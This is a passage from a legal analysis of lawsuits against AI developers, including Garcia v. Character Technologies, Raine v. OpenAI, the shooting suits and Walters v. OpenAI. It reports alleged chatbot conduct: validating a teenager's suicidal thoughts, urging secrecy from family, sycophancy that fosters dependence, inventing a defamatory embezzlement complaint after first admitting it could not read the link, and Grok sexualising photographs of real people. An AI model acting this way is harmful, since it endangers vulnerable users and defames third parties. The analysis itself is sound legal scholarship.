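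The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that they had failed to explain how the app resembled either one. Video games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to carry. She drew instead on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who doubted whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are "hateful". Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like Barrett's example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

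She expressly limited this to "this stage" of the litigation, so the order doesn't establish that chatbot output lacks protection. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds for decades. CDT and EFF, two digital-rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

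The critics have a point. If the right belongs to the listener, it is not obvious why a human author's intention should matter, since a reader can take an idea from a machine's text as easily as from a person's. To the extent that Conway answers this in the order, she says the defendants had to make that case and relied on loose analogies instead. Another judge with better briefs could easily disagree. Such a ruling would threaten claims about age checks or reporting tools less than claims about what a character said, which gives plaintiffs a second reason to frame their cases around design.

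### What the settlement left undecided

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, though she left the founders free to argue again that her court had no jurisdiction over them. Almost everything in the order is provisional, because Conway, like Judge Stein in the New York Times case, had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. Garcia then filed an amended complaint with more detail about the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025), but no jury considered it.

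In January 2026, Garcia settled with Character Technologies, both founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

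No court therefore decided whether the defendants had breached their duty. The company later added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, according to a CNN report carried in Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Those changes suggest that safer designs were feasible, but they would have been of limited use at trial because the federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect.

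Causation would have been at least as hard to prove. Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, and the defence could have argued that he might have died even if he had never used the app. Garcia alleged that she would have kept him off it if she had known of the danger. Conway accepted this for the failure-to-warn claim, but a jury might not have.

The order binds no other court, and the case settled before any appeals court ruled on the order's reasoning. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope". No later case has clearly tested Garcia's theory of duty. In April 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder and suicide. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*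 (2026), he said that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was not ruling on duty, but his remark suggests that the generalized risk in *McCain* will not be enough on its own for a plaintiff to win a verdict.

A widow has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow answered in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her claim would extend the zone of risk from the app's users to strangers whom a user attacks.

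### Who can still pay

A family that proves a developer breached its duty of care may still recover little if the developer has no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The winning bid for its platform was worth over $32 million, and Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property (the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the company owes.

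The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the bankruptcy court approves the sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, people with claims over past harms will generally have to seek payment from the proceeds rather than from the buyers. They usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. For anyone who has not settled, Conway's rulings on Google may matter more than her ruling on Character Technologies, because Google can afford to pay a judgment.

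## The lawsuits against OpenAI over suicide and violence

OpenAI has the money to pay a judgment, and it faces many more of these cases than Character Technologies did. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought in San Francisco after he died by suicide in April 2025. Their evidence of foreseeability is more specific than Megan Garcia's because it includes what OpenAI's systems detected while Adam was still talking to ChatGPT.

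### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family in October 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant within months, and that he told it about his anxiety and later about his thoughts of suicide. They allege that it validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods, and urged him to keep his feelings from his family when he wrote that he wanted someone to notice and stop him. They claim strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, and have also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. No jury has heard these allegations.

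OpenAI's systems classified 377 of the messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

A single flag would have been weak evidence of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of them. If a detector caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, then out of a million messages it would flag 495 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only a third of its flags would be right. But false alarms are much less likely to account for hundreds of flags on one account. Even if Adam had sent 20,000 harmless messages, this detector would have wrongly flagged only about 20. Hundreds of flags don't prove that a user is in danger, since a novelist writing about suicide might also set them off, but they are a very good reason for someone to look at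 the account.

OpenAI could argue that no employee read the messages. That would help it against a claim for punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud. It would help less against a negligence claim, because a company that builds a detector for suicidal messages should know what the detector finds.

The family also alleges that Altman brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the complaint as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). If that is true, it makes OpenAI look careless, but the family must still connect the shortened testing to Adam's death. Safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so a few more weeks of short test prompts might have revealed nothing. The family's expert would need to identify a test that a reasonable developer would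 have run and that would have exposed the problem.

The remaining allegations concern OpenAI's instructions to its models. The family says that when the company launched ChatGPT in 2022, the chatbot refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI instead told the chatbot to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI still told it not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

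These instructions are strong evidence of foreseeability, since a company that tells its model how to talk to suicidal users plainly expects to have some. They are weaker evidence of breach. OpenAI can defend the 2024 instruction as an attempt to avoid flat refusals, which can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A jury would have to decide whether a safer instruction was available, such as one that kept the conversation going but steered it firmly towards help.

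Edelson PC adds that after the February change, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If he started at about 30 chats a day, his chats also increased tenfold, so the share that mentioned self-harm may hardly have changed. The figures suggest that he grew more dependent on ChatGPT, but they don't establish that the new instruction caused this.

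Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the family's lawyers say the amended complaint changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The change could also help the family prove causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a merely negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the death. But intending to keep users engaged is not the same as intending to distress them, and the amended complaint still contains no separate claim for an intentional tort.

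### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

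OpenAI also pleaded that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT, including "unauthorized" and "unforeseeable" use, had caused or contributed to his death. It relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited anyone from using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

The referrals to help are OpenAI's best evidence that it took precautions, but they also weaken its case on foreseeability. Each one suggests that the software had detected a risk of suicide, so it is awkward for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen one. A jury would also want to know what ChatGPT wrote after each referral, because giving a helpline number is a poor safeguard if the chatbot then goes back to discussing suicide.

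Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise a more serious problem for his parents, who must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death. His history doesn't defeat their claim by itself, since defendants are generally liable for the harm they cause even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Such users also weren't unusual. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implies that about a million of its 700 million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But OpenAI published that estimate six months after Adam died, so the family would have to show what the company knew or could have measured earlier.

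### Why breaking the terms of use does not settle the matter

California allows misuse as a complete defence to strict product liability only in extreme cases, so a user's ordinary failure to follow instructions is not enough. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

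The Supreme Court of California explained the reason in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972). A bread van collided with another vehicle, a metal fastener broke, and the bread trays came loose and threw the driver through the windscreen. The defendant argued that vehicles are not meant for collisions. The court answered that manufacturers must allow for accidents, whatever use they intended, because accidents are a foreseeable part of driving.

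OpenAI's terms of use have the same weakness. A company usually forbids self-harm because it expects some users to be at risk of it, so the prohibition is evidence that the use was foreseeable. The parental consent rule helps OpenAI little more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) mentions age classifications of 12+ and 13+ that the company claimed for its app, and a company that offers an app to thirteen-year-olds can expect some of them not to ask their parents. The rule against bypassing safeguards is more useful to OpenAI, but the misuse defence would be much stronger against a user who spent hours inventing a new kind of attack than against a boy who told the chatbot how he felt.

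OpenAI can still cite the terms to answer the claim that it gave no warning, though a sentence in a long contract is a weak warning to a teenager. It cannot use them to disclaim strict liability, because the Supreme Court of California held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964) that a manufacturer's contract does not limit what it owes for injuries from a defective product. OpenAI also cannot blame its software, because California now bars defendants from using the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

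### How comparative fault reduces damages

Misuse that falls short of a complete defence can still reduce what the company pays. California courts once dismissed a negligence claim if the plaintiff had been even slightly careless. The state's Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). The jury now assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. If it sets the damages at $10 million and finds the user 20% responsible, the company pays $8 million. A user who was 90% responsible would still recover $1 million.

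A jury would judge Adam against a reasonable person of his age, intelligence and experience. Whether it should assign any fault to a suicidal boy is a harder question. Courts in some other states have refused to reduce damages when a hospital admitted a patient to prevent suicide and the patient then died by suicide. OpenAI never took custody of Adam, so it has a better argument for a reduction than a hospital would. That argument is weaker if the chatbot encouraged the act for which OpenAI now blames him.

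Comparative fault therefore partly addresses the complaint that foreseeability makes companies pay for everything their users do. A finding that misuse was foreseeable lets the claim proceed, but the jury can still consider the user's conduct when it assigns fault.

### The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings

The people hurt in the two shooting cases had never agreed to OpenAI's terms and took no part in the conversations with ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, a ChatGPT user attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, about eight months after OpenAI had banned the user's account. Families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April, alleging that the company had supplied a dangerously defective chatbot. They also say the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities, according to Michigan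 Public (2026).

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a further allegation in later suits, that officials responsible for public relations, including global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overrode a recommendation by OpenAI's safety team to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of its internal decisions.

The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting on 17 April 2025 is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, but that addresses only part of a claim like hers. A company may know that its chatbot sometimes gives advice useful to attackers without knowing which users will become attackers. That general knowledge is enough to require reasonable safeguards against dangerous answers, although the company can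 be blamed for not reporting a particular user only if it knew that user would become an attacker.

This distinction gives the two groups of plaintiffs different strengths. The widow's better claim concerns design, since she can argue that a reasonable developer would have made ChatGPT less willing to help. The Tumbler Ridge families have much better evidence about the individual user, because OpenAI had singled out the account and banned it. The ban proves that OpenAI saw a problem, but it was also a precaution, and the company can argue that eight months later it no longer had any control over the person.

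Software alone can rarely predict which users will become violent. Suppose that one user in 10 million will commit a mass shooting, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. Among 700 million users, it would flag 63 future attackers and 70,000 other people, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be dangerous. Reporting all of them to the police would be useless and would seriously invade people's privacy. Human reviewers can narrow the list by reading the conversations, so the alleged recommendation by OpenAI's safety team matters much more than the original flag.

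If California law applies, OpenAI might have to pay only part of the damages even if it is found liable. Under a 1986 California statute, a defendant pays only its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as grief, but may have to pay all of the economic losses. If a jury awarded $2 million in economic and $8 million in non-economic damages and assigned 75% of the fault to the gunman, a negligent company with the remaining 25% would pay the $2 million plus a quarter of the $8 million, or $4 million in total. A court may instead apply British Columbia law to the Tumbler Ridge cases, since the shooting happened there.

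### The duty to warn after Tarasoff

In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her two months later.

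People usually have no legal duty to protect others from criminals. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police.

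The therapists had objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court replied that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that these therapists had allegedly predicted the violence. The Tumbler Ridge families can make the same argument if they prove that OpenAI's reviewers considered the user dangerous enough to report.

But the plaintiffs face two other obstacles. A court might well refuse to find a special relationship, because OpenAI is not a therapist and has never met its hundreds of millions of users. The victims may also have been too hard to identify. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if the county released him. The county sent him home, and he killed a boy within a day. The Supreme Court of California found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no identifiable victim. California's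 legislature later similarly limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable people. A general plan to shoot people at a school would be hard to fit within these rules, although the police could have acted on such a report without knowing any victim's name.

California courts have been just as cautious about suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court refused to hold pastors liable for failing to send a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. A claim that OpenAI should have alerted Adam Raine's parents is therefore riskier for the plaintiffs than a claim that its chatbot encouraged him. *Nally* concerned a failure to prevent a death, so it is much less help to a company whose product allegedly made one more likely.

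### The states' claims of deception

State attorneys general can avoid most of these difficulties by suing over what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. They accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, in what Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* also describes as a consumer protection case.

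The main accusation in the eight suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say the app's age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research created a false appearance of safety. The states also accuse the company of wrongly describing ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

A state can generally prove deception by showing that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It does not have to show that the seller should have foreseen a particular injury, or that anyone typed a forbidden prompt. Nor can a company defend itself by arguing that language models are probabilistic, because it can describe a product accurately even if it cannot predict each output.

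Failure rates are still relevant as evidence of whether a company's safety claim was true. In March 2026, OpenAI measured that about one reply in 27,000 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. Whether a chatbot with that rate is "safe" is debatable, since parents may accept some risk, as they do with bicycles. A court may also dismiss words like "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk, but a specific promise, such as suitability for thirteen-year-olds, is easier to test. Even then, a company could satisfy the remedy for deception by publishing an honest failure rate without making its chatbot any safer.

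In addition to alleging false statements, the states accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitating human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The data claims do not require foreseeable injury, but a claim that a design was *unfair* is closer to negligence. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A court applying this test therefore considers likelihood, severity and benefit, much as it would under Learned Hand's formula.

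### Where the cases stood in December 2026

In *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court combined *Raine* with 11 other California cases on 3 February for joint handling before trial. OpenAI supported this and Adam's parents opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a new judge could take over, which stopped OpenAI from challenging the complaints in the meantime.

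By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and the strict liability claims depend on the answer. No verdict or settlement in *Raine* had become public.

| Case | Court | Latest reported step |
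|---|---|---|
| *Raine* and 32 other cases | San Francisco Superior Court | Joint proceedings before trial; no trial date reported |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (a murder and suicide) | Federal court in California | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the case in favour of a parallel state case, April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge families | Federal court in San Francisco | First seven complaints filed in April 2026; further suits reported in September |
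| Widow of a Florida State University victim | Federal court in Florida | OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026; widow opposed in October |
| Florida | State court | Complaint filed in June 2026 |
| Eight other states | One state court in each | Complaints filed on 14 October 2026 |
| Texas | State court | Complaint filed on 23 October 2026 |

The newer cases will test how far earlier events put OpenAI on notice of the risk. One of the 33 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that Mathias's interactions with ChatGPT led him to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and kept the conversation going after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. By then OpenAI had been sued over several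 suicides and had published its own estimates of how many users were at risk, so it would have difficulty arguing that such a conversation was unforeseeable. But it had also updated its safeguards, and it can argue that reasonable care required nothing more.

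## Walters v. OpenAI and the known tendency to make false statements

OpenAI has already won one case by arguing that it knew of a risk and took reasonable care against it. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement charge against him. In Georgia, defamation requires a false and damaging statement about the plaintiff, made to someone else, with at least negligence on the defendant's part. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, found that OpenAI had not been negligent, although it had warned since ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot sometimes makes things up.

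### What the journalist asked and what he got

Frederick Riehl edits a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF). On 3 May 2023 SAF sued the attorney general of Washington state, and Riehl wanted a summary of the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.

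AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that Riehl tried the same link twice more and ChatGPT then produced a summary anyway. It described Walters as SAF's former treasurer and chief financial officer and accused him of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had never held either post, and nobody had sued him. ChatGPT also supplied the full text of an imaginary complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. It mentioned that its knowledge ended in September 2021 only when Riehl asked for news reports. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

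OpenAI had warned the user several times, including in a line under the text box which stated that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Its terms of use attributed errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", in a passage that Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes. OpenAI gave this as a reason for users to check the answers, whereas Loesel treats it as a reason why developers cannot comply with a foreseeability rule.

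### Whether releasing ChatGPT was careless in itself

Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. He had good evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI's own expert agreed that every major language model could produce such false statements, known as hallucinations.

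Cason held that this knowledge was not enough. In passages Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she wrote that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Walters's theory would impose strict liability, because a developer would be liable for any mistaken output however much care it had taken, even if it had spent a billion dollars on accuracy.

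Learned Hand's formula leads to the same answer. Walters had proved that the probability of error was above zero, but not how large it was. The only precaution he proposed was to keep ChatGPT off the market, and the burden of that precaution is the loss of everything useful that ChatGPT does. A release can still be negligent, and Cason's word "merely" allows for that possibility. No sensible developer would release a chatbot that accused one in ten of the people it described of a crime, for example. Her ruling is also compatible with *Garcia*, which settled only that the defendants owed a duty of care, because Walters failed on breach.

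Walters failed to show negligence mainly because he lacked evidence. Defamation law holds a publisher to the skill and experience normal in its profession. Judge Cason found nothing to show what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. According to *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025), Walters had offered no testimony, documents or expert report on the subject. He addressed negligence in a single sentence of his 21-page brief, asserting that OpenAI had not contested the issue and that a jury should decide it anyway. OpenAI had contested it under a separate heading.

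OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, therefore went unanswered. He said the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce hallucinations by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then tuning them with human feedback. Cason concluded that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care, citing its "industry-leading" work on accuracy and its repeated warnings.

A better-prepared plaintiff could have made much more use of the conversation. ChatGPT correctly refused to summarise a document it could not open, then complied when Riehl persisted. An expert could have repeated that sequence a few thousand times, counted how often the model invented a document's contents, and asked whether further training would have made it keep refusing. In a brief supporting neither side, a New York University law clinic similarly proposed asking whether an alternative design would have prevented the output,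 according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. This test would not make every release negligent, but it would require the developer to explain its choices.

Cason's reliance on industry practice is harder to defend. Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the dominant company, more or less sets the standard by which the court judged it. A company can also be ahead of its competitors and still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Learned Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a worthwhile precaution. Custom matters more in defamation, where the profession's normal skill is part of the test. "Industry-leading" efforts should therefore help OpenAI less in *Raine*, where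 a jury can find that the whole industry did too little.

### Why the ruling is a narrow precedent

Walters would have lost even if he had proved negligence, because Cason gave other reasons that were each sufficient.

One of Cason's grounds was that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, as defamation requires. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional" answers before and had received the warnings. This is the most doubtful part of the decision, because Riehl testified that he found the output "very convincing", was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters", and did not believe ChatGPT when it denied having internet access. A judge deciding a case without a trial must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the losing side, so another judge might have left the question to a jury.

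The weight Cason gave to disclaimers could also protect chatbot companies from almost every defamation claim, since they all publish them. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that disclaimers will remain effective as people come to trust AI more. That seems right, because a disclaimer is a precaution only to the extent that readers act on it, and the person defamed usually never sees it.

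Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least in debates about gun rights. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Walters argued that OpenAI's constant warnings about false statements showed this awareness. As AEI reports, Cason required evidence about "the specific challenged output itself", and there was none. So although foreseeing errors in general can help to prove negligence, it does not prove actual malice. Because no employee reads an answer before the user does, a public figure will hardly ever win a defamation suit over the first appearance of a falsehood.

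Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires. The decision comes from a single trial court and does not bind other courts. Lambert lists questions the decision leaves open, including what happens when the reader believes the statement, when the plaintiff can prove a loss, and when the company already knows about the falsehood.

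### Later suits over falsehoods the company had heard about

A Minnesota solar contractor, Wolf River Electric, alleges all three. Late in 2024 customers began cancelling contracts, and some said they had read on Google that the firm had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices, though no such lawsuit existed. The company's managers found the claim in the AI-written answer at the top of Google's search results and tried to correct it with Google's tools but could not, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The company sued in March 2025.

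Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence. The failed corrections would most help its claim for the contracts it lost afterwards. For those, it can point to an easy precaution, removing one false statement about one business, that leaves the rest of Google's service intact. For earlier losses, it faces the same difficulty as Walters, because it must show that a reasonable developer would have built the system differently. The case had not reached that question by late October 2025, when the parties were still disputing whether it belonged in state or federal court.

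The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he was at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He alleged that he had told Meta about the error months earlier. Because he is prominent, he would probably have had to prove actual malice, and the obvious way to do so would have been to show that Meta had received his complaint and ignored it. The parties settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on that argument. Starbuck brought a similar suit against Google in October 2025. An earlier claim, by a man whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist, went to private arbitration, which makes a public ruling unlikely.

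A German court went further in 2026, when the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI-generated summaries that linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). The publishers had sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February still returned much the same answer (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because it combined material from several websites into an independent answer. Google said it would appeal (TechHelp, *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*). German courts can generally order a defendant to stop without finding it careless, so the ruling does not settle what reasonable care would have required.

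### Why models guess

Some errors are hard to avoid when a model learns from text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their main example. No pattern connects a person's name with a date, so a model can only remember the birthday or guess it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts after initial training is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

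Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that is honest about its limits. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose the developer wants an answer only when the model's chance p of being right exceeds a threshold t. It deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, which makes the expected score from guessing

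p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 50% sure loses one point on average and does better to decline.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes the paper awkward for the company. White testified that predicting and preventing every error was nearly impossible. That may well be true, but a developer can reduce errors without predicting each one, by changing what it rewards. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of the company's small models on a test of factual questions. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A court would still have to judge OpenAI's conduct in May 2023 by what a reasonable developer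 knew then, so the paper is more useful in claims over later models.

### Whether today's measurements would fill the gap

Public tests now compare developers on this tendency. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

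Walters could have used these figures to answer the claim that OpenAI led the industry in avoiding mistakes. If an expert explained them and tied them to a specific precaution, they would probably get a negligence claim past the point where his failed. They would not prove carelessness on their own. A model that declines more often also withholds some correct answers, and a model with a high guessing rate may still make fewer errors overall because it knows more. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest makes about 12 errors, while one that answers 30 correctly and guesses on 20% of the rest makes 14.

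The test also uses general factual questions, whereas a defamation plaintiff needs to know how often a model invents accusations against real people. Many products let the model search the web before it answers, which can prevent some errors but, as Wolf River's experience suggests, not others. Leading developers also differ so much that it is hard to say what the profession's normal skill is. If a plaintiff called OpenAI's models unusually reckless, OpenAI could respond that Google's are unusually cautious.

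Causation depends on which competing model the court uses as the standard. If two models know the same facts and false accusations fall in proportion to the rate of guessing, cutting that rate from 59% to 11% would prevent about 81% of them, so the falsehood at issue probably would not have appeared. Cutting it to 50% would prevent only about 15%, and the plaintiff would lose, because a civil claim must be more likely true than not. An expert could avoid these assumptions by running the plaintiff's prompts through both models many times and counting the false accusations.

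## Grok's sexualised images and the effect of earlier reports

Mark Walters had no evidence of how often ChatGPT invented accusations, or that OpenAI knew about the one against him. There is much more evidence against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI). In late December 2025 and January 2026, its chatbot, Grok, sexualised photographs of real women and children thousands of times an hour in response to short, plain requests. Journalists had reported similar behaviour in May 2025.

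### From the first reports to the January restrictions

Users of X, Musk's social network, can address Grok in a public post and get a public answer. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that people were using it to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis or lingerie. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that an "edit image" button appeared in late December and that many complaints followed. A request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough to get an altered image. Futurism noted that these images appeared directly on X, where almost anyone could see them.

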